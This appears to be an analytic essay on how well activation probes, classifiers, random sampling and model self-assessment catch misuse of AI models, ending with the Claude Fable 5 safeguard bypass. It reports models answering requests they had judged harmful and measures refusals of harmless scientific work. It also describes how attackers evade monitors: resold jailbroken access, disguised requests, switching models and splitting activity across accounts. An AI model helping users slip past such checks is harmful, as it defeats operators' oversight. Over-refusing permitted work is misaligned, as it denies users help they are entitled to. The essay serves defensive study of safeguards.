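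Researchers outside the companies don't know either. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, reports a significant gap in knowledge about how the risks of AI-enabled cyber misuse are spread across attackers, especially those below expert level. The study's experiment gives some evidence of how much AI helps people at different skill levels, but it can't show how many people at each level want to attack anyone.

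### The attackers nobody counts

Company reports cover people who got caught. Skilled evaders are therefore under-represented, and nobody knows by how much.

Suppose a company catches 90 casual attackers and 10 skilled ones. If it catches 90% of casual attackers and 10% of skilled ones, there were 100 of each. If it catches only 1% of skilled attackers, there were 1,000 of them. Skilled attackers would be 50% of all attackers in the first case and 91% in the second, but 10% of those caught in both. The company can't correct its records because it doesn't know what percentage of skilled attackers it catches.

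Published case studies have a second bias in the other direction. Companies write about unusual and serious operations, so skilled attackers are probably over-represented compared with everyone the company caught. The two biases don't cancel in any predictable way. Guru and colleagues also chose their 832 accounts because the accounts had enough detail to classify, which may favour heavy users of the platform.

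Discoveries by outsiders can partly show how many operations a company misses. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. If outside investigators independently found 20 such operations and the company already knew about 15, its detection rate would be roughly 75%. That estimate would probably be too high, because operations that outsiders can find are likely to be easier for the company to find too.

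Skilled attackers may also be hard to recognise even when a company looks at their traffic. Anthropic's investigators regard open malicious intent as a sign that a biological threat actor is not very sophisticated. More capable actors make requests that look like ordinary research. The evidence against them often comes from the institution behind the request or the pattern across many conversations, and a probe that scores one exchange at a time has access to neither.

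### Fraud and biological weapons

The harm ratio probably varies widely by type of misuse. Probes seem well suited to catching fraud, because many people attempt it and each scam does limited damage. Stopping 90% of the clumsy attempts would prevent a lot of harm even if every professional got through.

However, a small group can commit a large volume of fraud. One app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played fictional people. In two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 users. If ordinary fraudsters on the same service reached 25 victims each, the studio would have done about as much harm as a thousand of them. That is well above the threshold of 99 in the example.

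The studio also didn't need an elaborate way around the safeguards. Its instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companion app. A better probe would not have helped in most cases, because nothing in any single exchange showed that the user was paying to talk to someone they believed was real. In a few sampled exchanges, though, the model's reasoning did mention the harm, so its activations may sometimes have contained something for a probe to detect.

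Mistaken flags are a particular problem when detecting fraud. MIT Sloan Management Review's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports that, according to OpenAI, people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. Up to three in four flags from a probe that detected only the topic would then be mistaken, mostly falling on potential victims.

Biological weapons are at the other extreme. Very few people would try to make one, but a single success could do more harm than all the fraud on a service. The relevant measure is expected harm, the chance of success multiplied by the damage. Suppose 990 novices each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing an outbreak, and 10 trained virologists each have a one-in-a-thousand chance. Each virologist then accounts for 1,000 times as much expected harm as each novice, so at the detection rates in the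 example a probe would avert only 17% of the total.

This calculation attributes all the harm an attacker does to the model, but a safeguard can prevent only the harm that the model's help adds. If the virologists could do nearly all of the work without the model, and its help accounts for a tenth of their chance of success, while novices depend on it completely, the ratio falls from 1,000 to 100 and the averted share rises to 50%. So the case for a probe against biological misuse is strongest if AI mainly helps novices. Anthropic designed its biological classifier with novices in mind, to keep known and potentially catastrophic weapons out of their reach.

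The five biological cases Anthropic published involve working scientists, and the company does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu in mammals could use only Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic thinks the help was mostly clerical. For another user, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system, and no classifier stopped it. Two other users worked on toxins largely without interruption.

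Anthropic says these last three cases got through because its classifiers were never meant to block that research. A more robust probe trained on the same definition of harm would also have let the research through. Anthropic concludes that it has to check who the user is in such areas, because the same request can serve a medical project or a weapons programme.

### Whether skill stays scarce

An attacker needs to know how to do the harm and how to get the model to help. Both skills may be getting easier to acquire, and each has different consequences for a probe.

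People who can evade safeguards sell access to those without the skill. Anthropic describes a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude is unavailable. A developer handled the evasion for all of them. After Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, the operator regained access within days. Google reports a market for services that resell jailbroken commercial models.

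If 200 of the 990 casual users in the example bought such access, they would become as hard to detect as the determined users. The share of harm averted would then fall from 83% to 68% if a determined user does 10 times as much harm as a casual one, but only from 17% to 16% if a determined user does 1,000 times as much. Sharing a method therefore reduces a probe's value most when casual users cause most of the harm.

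Models can also supply the skill needed to do harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. By September 2026, Anthropic's investigators no longer treated an attack's sophistication as a reliable sign of who was behind it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026), Sulmeyer argues that a shortage of human experts has been the main limit on what cyberattacks achieve strategically, and that AI eases that shortage.

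The experimental evidence is weaker. Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 people three series of hacking tasks between September 2025 and January 2026, and about half of them had AI tools. On the easiest series, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Hardly anyone completed the other two series, with or without AI, and most of the measured effects were not statistically significant.

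A trial of this size could easily miss a real effect. Even with all 157 people in a single comparison, the margin of error on a difference in completion rates could be as large as 16 percentage points either way, and novices were only part of the group. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are also well behind those available now. RAND's companion study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), compares AI agents working on their own with human participants and reaches a more worrying conclusion, which its title states.

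The findings from Anthropic's cases and the RAND trial can both be correct, because investigators picked out the cases as successes from an unknown number of failures, while the trial's results cover everyone who took part. Safeguards also slowed people down in the trial. Half of the participants with AI access met refusals, and 40% of the people refused needed three or more further attempts.

If models make casual users more harmful without making them better at evasion, a probe becomes more valuable. Suppose a determined user does 1,000 units of harm and AI raises a casual user's harm from 1 unit to 10. The share of harm the probe averts rises from 17% to 50%, and the amount rises from 1,891 units to 9,910. But an operator who looked only at the averted share would miss that the harm still getting through also rises, from 9,099 units to 9,990.

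This result depends on casual users staying easy to detect, but a person who knows nothing about probes could ask a model to disguise their requests, as the Gemini researchers did.

### Where blocked users go

A blocked user can try another model. If a share $m_i$ of the detected attackers of each type get equally good help elsewhere, the formula becomes

$$A = \frac{\sum_i n_i h_i d_i (1 - m_i)}{\sum_i n_i h_i}$$

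If 20% of detected casual users and 80% of detected determined users do this, the share of harm averted falls from 83% to 66% at a harm ratio of 10, and from 17% to 8% at a ratio of 1,000.

Some of Anthropic's cases show this kind of displacement. The platform for life scientists began using more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would refuse. Employees of the Chinese AI company Zhipu gave up trying to extract cyber capabilities from Claude Fable and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, expressly because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use several models at different stages, so some already have an alternative when one provider blocks them.

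Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to deal with because no operator is there to run a probe. *Guardrails Under Test*, a Homeland Security News Wire article on terrorist misuse, argues that users can probably remove the safeguards from every open-weight model, and that a release may be impossible to undo. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. In late 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* put the gap at less than a year.

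Many attackers still use commercial models. A criminal toolkit called Xanthorox was advertised as a private, self-hosted AI, but Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. The two Chinese influence operations used ChatGPT, even though OpenAI says China's strategy for such work emphasises Chinese open-weight models that run locally. OpenAI says it doesn't know why they chose ChatGPT. Convenience and better answers are plausible reasons, and either would mean that blocked attackers lose something useful.

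These examples have the same selection effect as the ban figures, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic see the attackers who chose their services and not those who run a model on their own computers. Anthropic did get glimpses of the second group. A consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The platform runs entirely on local models, so banning the consultant stopped further development but left the platform working.

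How much displacement matters depends on what the attacker needs. An open-weight model from last year can already write a convincing romance scam, so blocking a scammer on the newest commercial model may only make them switch models. If an attack requires an ability that only the newest models have, and open-weight models remain four months behind, a block delays the attacker by about four months. In cybersecurity, defenders can use that time to find and fix the flaws that the new models expose, but a weapons programme that expects to take years can wait.

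## What a probe is worth against the alternatives

A probe's value depends on what the operator would do without it. The operator might leave traffic unscreened, run an external classifier on all of it, run the same classifier on a random sample, or have the guarded model assess its own conversations. A probe with a given evasion rate can be worth using instead of some of these options but not others.

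### No screening

Anthropic accidentally tested the first alternative when its classifiers for biological weapons were off for eleven months on its human-feedback platforms. It later had Claude Sonnet 5 search that traffic for harmful biological content. According to The Next Web, the search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read the 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes.

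A working safeguard might therefore have prevented nothing in 133 million exchanges. But contractors doing assigned work are a poor guide to how the public behaves, and the search would have missed anything that Sonnet 5 didn't recognise. Severe harm can also be too rare to appear in a sample of this size. If one exchange in 500 million led to a catastrophe, a sample of 133 million would have about a 77% chance of containing none. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that many of the firms supplying the contractors could not have kept out even an unsophisticated malicious applicant. In the risk report that disclosed the gap, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible".

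A probe takes almost no compute to run, so it can be better than no screening even if it catches little misuse. Its main drawbacks are false positives and any extra risk the operator accepts because the probe is there.

### An external classifier on everything

Suppose a million exchanges include 100 harmful ones, and a classifier catches 90% of the harmful exchanges it reads, at a tenth of a cent per exchange read. Reading everything costs $1,000 and catches 90 harmful exchanges. If a probe selects 5.5% of the traffic for the classifier to read, the cost falls to $55, but the classifier never sees the harmful exchanges the probe misses. Reading the remaining traffic to try to catch those too would cost another $945.

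| Harmful exchanges the probe escalates | Caught with the probe as a gate | Extra caught by reading everything | Cost of each extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 88.2 | 1.8 | $525 |
| 50% | 45 | 45 | $21 |
| 10% | 9 | 81 | $12 |

The price per reading is invented, but at any price, each extra catch costs less when attackers can evade the probe more easily. Even $525 is very little to pay to stop someone building a biological weapon, so an operator that can afford to run the classifier on everything for that purpose has a good reason to keep doing so. Catching a romance scam may not be worth $525.

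However, many operators would not run the classifier on everything. Cunningham and colleagues write that Anthropic's first system was less practical to deploy because of its 23% extra computation and 0.38% refusal rate. If an operator ran the classifier on only half its traffic and left the rest unguarded, it would catch 45 of the 100 harmful exchanges, assuming they were evenly spread. A probe that covers all traffic and escalates half of the harmful exchanges to the classifier would also lead to 45 being caught. The probe would probably do better in practice, because attackers can move to the unguarded products.

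An operator with little computation to spare could also use a small language model as a monitor. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes matched or outperformed language-model monitors with about a billion parameters. But a business that builds a product on Claude through Anthropic's service can't read the model's activations, so it can't run its own probe. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* advises these customers to use a lightweight model, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, to screen user input before it reaches the main conversation.

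### A random sample

An operator with a limited budget could skip the probe and let the classifier read exchanges at random. Let $q$ be the share of traffic the budget covers, $r$ the share of harmful exchanges the classifier catches when it reads them, and $p$ the share of harmful exchanges the probe escalates. Random choice catches $q \times r$ of the harmful exchanges, and choice by probe catches $p \times r$. The probe does better when

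$$p\,r > q\,r, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > q$$

At Anthropic's escalation rate of 5.5%, attackers would have to evade the probe 94.5% of the time before escalating exchanges at random worked as well. The classifier's detection rate doesn't affect this threshold because it applies equally to both methods. If the classifier detects 90% of the harmful exchanges it receives, random escalation would catch about five out of 100 harmful exchanges, while a probe that attackers evade half the time would catch 45.

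This comparison leaves out the probe's own computation, which is tiny. It also assumes that the classifier catches the same share of the harmful exchanges it gets from either method. If the probe mostly escalates obvious cases, the classifier will catch a larger share of them than of random ones, which slightly favours the probe. If the classifier caught 99% of the harmful exchanges the probe escalated and 90% of those chosen at random, the probe would break even at 95% evasion instead of 94.5%.

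Many of the published evasion rates are well below the break-even point, where a probe catches no more attacks than a random sample of the same size. The selected Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and caught 57.5% of the attacks that a language model had rewritten, about 80 times as many as a random 0.7% sample would include. The Qwen probe in the watermarking study missed 93% of attacks adapted to a substitute, but it flagged only 1% of harmless text, so the 7% it caught was still seven times what a random sample would include. Some white-box attacks, however, reduced a probe's catch rate to zero, and a random sample of any size would do better than that.

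An attacker can't lower their chance of being in a random sample by changing their wording. An operator can therefore keep the probe and add a small sample to catch people who have learned to evade it. If the classifier reads a random 1% of all traffic and catches 90% of the harmful exchanges it reads, each harmful exchange has a 0.9% chance of detection. For someone with $n$ harmful exchanges who always evades the probe, the chance of at least one detection is

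$$1 - (1 - 0.01 \times 0.9)^n$$

With 100 harmful exchanges, this comes to about 60%. The last column of the table shows the result if the attacker's method also lowers the classifier's detection rate to 30%.

| Harmful exchanges | Detected at least once, classifier catches 90% | Detected at least once, classifier catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 60% | 26% |
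| 500 | 99% | 78% |

The formula treats detections as independent. If one disguise fools the classifier every time, the attacker goes undetected however many exchanges they have. The formula also counts exchanges per person, while an operator sees accounts. Someone who spreads 100 exchanges over ten accounts still has a 60% chance of losing at least one account, but each account has only an 8.6% chance of being detected.

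Adding the sample would raise the computation of Anthropic's production design from 3.5% to about 4.1% of what the earlier safeguards needed. Most flags from the sample would still be wrong, because only about one of every 10,000 sampled exchanges would be harmful, while a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about ten. The operator could identify the wrong flags by having the classifier read the rest of each flagged account's history, provided the conversations were stored. If each account had 100 exchanges, an attacker's other 99 would produce about 89 more flags, and an ordinary user's would usually produce none. Checking all eleven accounts would take only about 1,100 more readings.

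Sampling works best against people who need many answers, and it offers almost no protection against someone who needs only one. Banning an account afterwards does not take back an answer the attacker has already read. Anthropic acknowledged a related limit in its May 2025 report on the safeguards for its most capable models at the time, saying that those safeguards protect less when a little guidance is enough to do harm. It considered such threats less likely than the ones it had focused on, but said it was uncertain about that.

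### How many refusals can be correct

If Anthropic's production design refuses 0.05% of a million exchanges, it refuses 500. If 100 of the million are harmful and the system catches all of them, the other 400 refusals, or 80%, are mistakes. The share of mistakes rises to 82% if it catches 90 of the harmful exchanges and 91% if it catches 45.

| Harmful exchanges per million | Highest possible share of correct refusals |
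|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 20% |
| 500 | 100% |

Nobody has published the true rate of misuse in Claude's traffic. In the contractor data, excluding red-teaming, the search flagged fewer than one outside transcript per million exchanges, and none was clearly concerning. If public traffic were similar, nearly every refusal would be a mistake.

A low share of correct refusals doesn't by itself make a safeguard a bad bargain. Let $H$ be the harm that a correct refusal prevents and $c$ the cost of a mistaken one. With 90 correct refusals and 410 mistakes, the system is worth running if

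$$90\,H > 410\,c, \quad \text{or} \quad H > 4.6\,c$$

Most operators would accept 4.6 denied answers to stop one serious attempt at a biological weapon, but they might not accept that many to stop one misleading product review. If only one exchange in the million were harmful and the system caught it, the other 499 refusals would be mistakes, and $H$ would have to exceed $499\,c$.

If people review the flags, their time sets another limit. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that an operator's review capacity determines the false-positive rate it can accept, because misuse is rare and most flagged traffic is harmless. It cites earlier work in which reviewers could examine only 2% of cases. If a service handles ten million conversations a day and its team can read 1,000 of them, it can accept a false-positive rate of about 0.01%. Some monitors can't reach a rate that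 low at any threshold.

### Who pays for false positives

Mistaken refusals do not affect all users equally. In the example with 500 refusals, at least 400 are mistakes. If they fell evenly on all users, each harmless exchange would have a 0.04% chance of refusal, which few people would notice. If they all fell on questions about biology and chemistry, which make up 1% of traffic, 4% of those questions would be refused. A scientist who asked 50 of them would then have an 87% chance of at least one refusal.

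This matters for probes because Anthropic's probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than its external classifiers did, though Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many more. The second classifier can clear most of these requests, but the probe's score also counts in the final decision, so the full system may keep some of the probe's tendency to flag harmless science.

Unnecessary refusals can also do harm. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan describes Anthropic's guidance to measure how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but it would leave people in crisis without support. The guidance concerns models' own behaviour, but a classifier that blocks the conversation has the same effect on the user.

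Systems that block requests need much lower false-positive rates than systems that only record them. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic's defence against distillation, which blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. A monitor that never interrupts the user can work with a rate of 1%, but it still wrongly flags 10,000 of every million harmless conversations. At that rate, a person who has 100 harmless conversations has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. They lose privacy if the operator keeps the flagged conversation for longer or a stranger reads it.

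### A model that assesses its own conversations

In October 2026, Anthropic described a cheap monitoring method that doesn't use a probe (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation. The user sees neither the instruction nor Claude's answer.

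On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Among high-priority conversations, it flagged 94%. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't count misuse that it missed. If the stronger classifier caught 90% of harmful conversations and self-assessment found nothing beyond them, self-assessment would have caught about 70% of all harmful conversations.

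Self-assessment takes little extra computation because Claude can reuse its KV cache, the intermediate results a language model stores for text it has already processed. A separate classifier would have to read the whole conversation again, while Claude only has to process a short instruction and write a few tokens. ABP Live, an Indian news outlet, reports that self-assessment adds about ten tokens and less than 2% more computation, compared with up to 24% for Anthropic's older safeguards and 16% for OpenAI's. Ten tokens leave little room for a sentence of explanation, so that figure may describe conversations in which Claude finds nothing to report.

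Self-assessment that adds 2% to the guarded model's computation would need far more than a probe, which adds about 0.001% by the estimate for Gemma. It would also need more than Anthropic's complete cascade of a probe and a classifier, which would add roughly 0.8% if the earlier safeguards added 23%. But it would be a much better use of computation than running a large classifier on a random sample of traffic. If the classifier uses 25% as much computation as the guarded model, a 2% budget lets it read 8% of traffic. With a 90% detection rate, it would catch 7.2% of harmful conversations, so self-assessment would have to miss about 93% of them to do equally badly.

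Self-assessment should improve as models do, since the model that holds the conversation also judges it. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that when Anthropic tested four sizes of model at a 1% false-positive rate, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. It also reports that removing all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data hardly reduced detection of either. A probe's design offers no comparable benefit, since its weights encode only the distinction it learned from its training examples. But a probe might also improve with the guarded model if that model represents harmful intent more clearly.

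*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* independently supports using general models as monitors. In its tests, asking a general-purpose language model whether a question was harmful worked much better than using specialised filters on the market.

### Whether a fooled model can judge itself

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that self-assessment relies on a model that may just have been jailbroken. If a false story persuaded Claude to help, that story is still in the conversation when Claude assesses the exchange. A small external model understands less, but it has not been replying under the jailbreak's influence. O'Shei expects companies to keep both kinds of check.

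A model can recognise that a request is harmful and still help with it. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the questions it had correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Asking the model to assess the exchange afterwards could catch such cases, because it had already judged the question correctly. However, those models are now old, and the questions did not target self-assessment. Business Today reports that Anthropic itself cautions that self-assessment may miss harmful activity, especially when users try to get around the safeguards.

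A probe is not fully independent of the guarded model either, because it reads that model's activations. A persuasive story can't persuade the probe itself, which only computes a weighted sum, but it can change the activations that go into the sum. An operator could test whether the probe and self-assessment fail on the same attacks by running both on the same red-teaming data and measuring how often self-assessment flags attacks that the probe misses. Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. This suggests that its errors differ from those of Anthropic's other safeguards, but it doesn't show how they compare with a probe's.

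### Monitoring across many requests

At a 1% false-positive rate, most individual flags are wrong. If 100 of a million conversations were harmful, a probe would raise about 10,000 mistaken flags and 78 correct ones, or about one correct flag in 130. Grouping flags by account makes them much more informative. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic does this every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to its safety team.

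Suppose an account has 100 harmless conversations in a day, each with an independent 1% chance of being flagged. The chance of ten or more flags is about one in 13 million. An account with 100 harmful conversations would get about 78 flags. The operator could therefore investigate every account with at least ten flags in a day and almost never investigate an ordinary user.

But mistaken flags are not independent, because people tend to keep asking about the same subjects. If each of a virologist's harmless conversations has a 10% chance of being flagged, the virologist has a better than even chance of reaching ten flags. An attacker who evades self-assessment nine times in ten would get about as many. Someone has to read the conversations to tell the virologist from the attacker.

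Grouping also helps operators find large-scale misuse that a single conversation wouldn't reveal. ABP Live reports that in August 2026, self-assessment flagged more than 100,000 cases of material related to child abuse from one customer, which Anthropic reported to the authorities. 凤凰网 reports that in September, self-assessment led Anthropic to a group using Claude to automate romance scams.

Averaging a user's scores over many exchanges could make a probe more useful, because the operator can store the score for every exchange at almost no cost. Suppose ordinary exchanges average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and an attacker keeps every exchange below the escalation threshold of 0.5 but averages 0.15. If all harmless users had the same long-run average, the standard error over 100 exchanges would be 0.01, and the attacker would be ten standard errors above an ordinary user. But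 harmless users differ from one another. If their long-run averages have a standard deviation of 0.05, the attacker is only about two standard deviations above the mean, and about one harmless user in 40 would score at least as high. A high average would therefore justify running a stronger check, but not banning the user.

Some customers do not let a provider keep their conversations, which makes it harder to look for patterns. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* explains that older safeguards for these customers screened each request separately, so they could miss an attack whose individual steps looked harmless. Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 23 November 2026 to address this. The conversations stay in storage the customer controls, and an automated system examines them together and reports possible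 threats.

Abdullahi adds in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's own security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back, while Anthropic receives only information about the case. This should work well when an outsider has stolen an account or an AI agent exceeds its instructions. It is a weaker defence if the customer is the attacker, because nobody outside the customer's organisation reads the conversations.

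### Blocking during a reply and reviewing afterwards

Self-assessment starts only after Claude has finished a reply, so it can't interrupt the reply as a cascade with a probe can. Business Today reports that Anthropic uses self-assessment as passive monitoring and still relies on its real-time safeguards to block harmful requests.

An operator could use a self-assessment to block the next message, or could record the result silently. 凤凰网 explains that a blocked attacker can tell which message triggered the safeguard and then try different wording. A silent flag gives the attacker no such feedback, and they may continue until there is enough evidence to ban the account, but they also keep receiving answers during that time.

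Suppose a cascade with a probe stops 45 of 100 harmful exchanges, the model answers the other 55, and self-assessment later flags 78% of harmful exchanges that the model answered. If the two methods' errors are independent, self-assessment flags about 43 of the 55, and both methods miss about 12.

| Safeguards | Harmful exchanges answered | Answered and flagged later | Answered and never flagged |
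|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade with a probe | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| Self-assessment | 100 | 78 | 22 |
| Both | 55 | 43 | 12 |

Adding a probe to self-assessment does little to help an operator find a scammer who sends hundreds of messages, because either method alone would flag the scammer many times. If a single answer could help cause a catastrophe, the number in the second column matters most, and self-assessment doesn't reduce it. The probe's cascade prevents 45 of the 100 answers, although an external classifier that read everything and caught 90% would prevent twice as many. The figures for "both" are optimistic if attacks that evade the probe also tend to fool self-assessment. They also leave out bans, which could prevent an attacker's later exchanges.

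## When a safeguard gives false assurance

A developer that trusts its probe too much may take risks it would otherwise have avoided, which could lead to more misuse than having no probe.

This argument has four premises:

1. Determined attackers can evade the probe.
2. Developers, customers or officials treat its presence as evidence that the risk is low.
3. They therefore release more capable models or spend less on other safeguards.
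4. The added risk exceeds the misuse that the probe stops.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If determined attackers couldn't evade the probe, people would be right to trust it. If people didn't trust it too much, or did but took no more risk as a result, its weakness would cause no extra harm. If they did take more risk, but the probe stopped more misuse than that risk led to, it would still be worth having. The first premise alone shows only that a probe has limited value, mostly against less skilled attackers.

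False assurance also differs from a deliberate gamble. Suppose a new model would cause 100 units of harm without a safeguard, and its developer will accept at most 20. The developer believes its probe stops 90% of the harm, so it expects 10 units and releases the model. If the probe actually stops only half, the release causes 50 units, and the developer would not have released the model if it had known. A developer that knew the probe stops only half, and was willing to accept 60 units, would cause the same harm by releasing the model, but it would be taking that risk deliberately.

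The evasion studies by Bailey, Kramár and their colleagues support the first premise. Wang, Wei and colleagues put "false sense of security" in their title, but they tested how probes handle unfamiliar data, not how developers respond to probes. Anthropic accepts part of the third premise about its own releases. Nobody seems to have argued in print for the strongest form of the argument, that probes cause more misuse than they stop.

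### When the added risk is greater

The fourth premise depends on what the developer would have done without the probe. Let $H$ be the harm from releasing the model unprotected, $A$ the share of that harm the probe averts, and $t$ the chance that the developer would have held the model back if it had no probe. With the probe, the developer releases the model and the expected harm is $(1-A)H$. Without it, the developer releases the model with probability $1-t$, so the expected harm is $(1-t)H$. The probe makes things worse if

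$$(1-A)H > (1-t)H, \quad \text{which means} \quad t > A$$

In the earlier example with 990 casual and 10 determined users, the probe averted 83% of the harm when a determined user did ten times as much damage as a casual one. In that case, the probe would do more harm than good only if the developer would otherwise have been more than 83% likely to hold the model back. When a determined user did a thousand times as much damage, the probe averted 17% of the harm, so a 20% chance that the developer would otherwise have held the model back would be enough. The formula ignores the model's benefits, which a developer would also count.

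Cutting back another safeguard can have the same effect as releasing a stronger model. A cascade cuts back its later checks by design when its probe determines which inputs reach them.

### Evidence from roads and airports

In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the safety rules the US had introduced for new cars in the 1960s had not reduced road deaths overall. He concluded that fewer people died inside cars, but that drivers had become less careful and more pedestrians died as a result. Researchers call this response risk compensation, and they disagree about how large it is. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared US states that had adopted seat-belt laws at different times. They found that belts saved lives, and they found no significant evidence that drivers who wore them endangered other people more.

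This research gives some support to the third premise and much less to the fourth, since people can take more risk and still end up safer. But developers are only loosely comparable to drivers. A reckless driver may get hurt, while a misused model mostly harms people outside the company, so a developer has less reason to be careful. A developer may also take more risk without feeling safer, because it has a written policy of releasing a model once the safeguards are good enough. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* describes something close to this as current practice, in which evaluations before release inform both the conditions of release and the design of safeguards.

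In his 2003 book *Beyond Fear*, the security writer Bruce Schneier popularised the term "security theatre" for measures, such as airport checks, that make people feel safer without making them much safer. He later argued that some theatre is worthwhile, because people can fear a rare danger more than they should. Both arguments rest more on examples than on measurements. The term doesn't fit probes well, because they stop real misuse and most users never notice them. But a probe might falsely reassure managers, business customers and officials, who mostly know it from company documents.

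### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The release of Claude Fable 5 is the best public test of these premises. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. It hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. On 9 June it released Fable 5, describing the safeguards in its launch post as "robust enough for a general release". If a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same model without some of these safeguards, only to selected partners.

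Anthropic's posts about the release describe the classifiers without mentioning activation probes, but its system card shows that Anthropic uses one against cyber misuse. The probe runs before a trained language model in a cascade like the one NeuralTrust reported for the later Claude Opus 5.

Within three days of the launch, the US government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the government's reaction to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* reports that they gave the company 90 minutes and that a senior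 official later called export controls "a last resort".

The government imposed the controls on 12 June, barring foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

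### Whether the bypass was dangerous

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. But Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic has not said whether this classifier is a probe.

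Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter tuned to one technique. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change, and Anthropic says the center's researchers considered both versions extraordinarily strong. If so, the new classifier may have done more to end the dispute than to reduce the risk.

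Several outside experts agreed that the bypass was minor. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read a copy of the research that Anthropic gave her. She saw in it the normal work of defenders, who find a bug, fix it and test the fix. She and dozens of others signed an open letter that opposed the controls and pointed out that other models could reproduce the results. The signatories use these models in their work, so they had an interest in regaining access, but they did not admire the safeguards. Moussouris objects to "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way.

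Officials may have had other information. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the same bypass. The basis for the suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic disputes it.

The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes the irony that Anthropic, after months of warning about the hacking abilities of its Mythos models, had to argue that models already on the market could do similar things. Both claims can be true if the bypass unlocked only ordinary abilities, but an official who had taken the warnings seriously had reason to be alarmed by any bypass.

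### The safety margin

Anthropic's defence relies on what it calls a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

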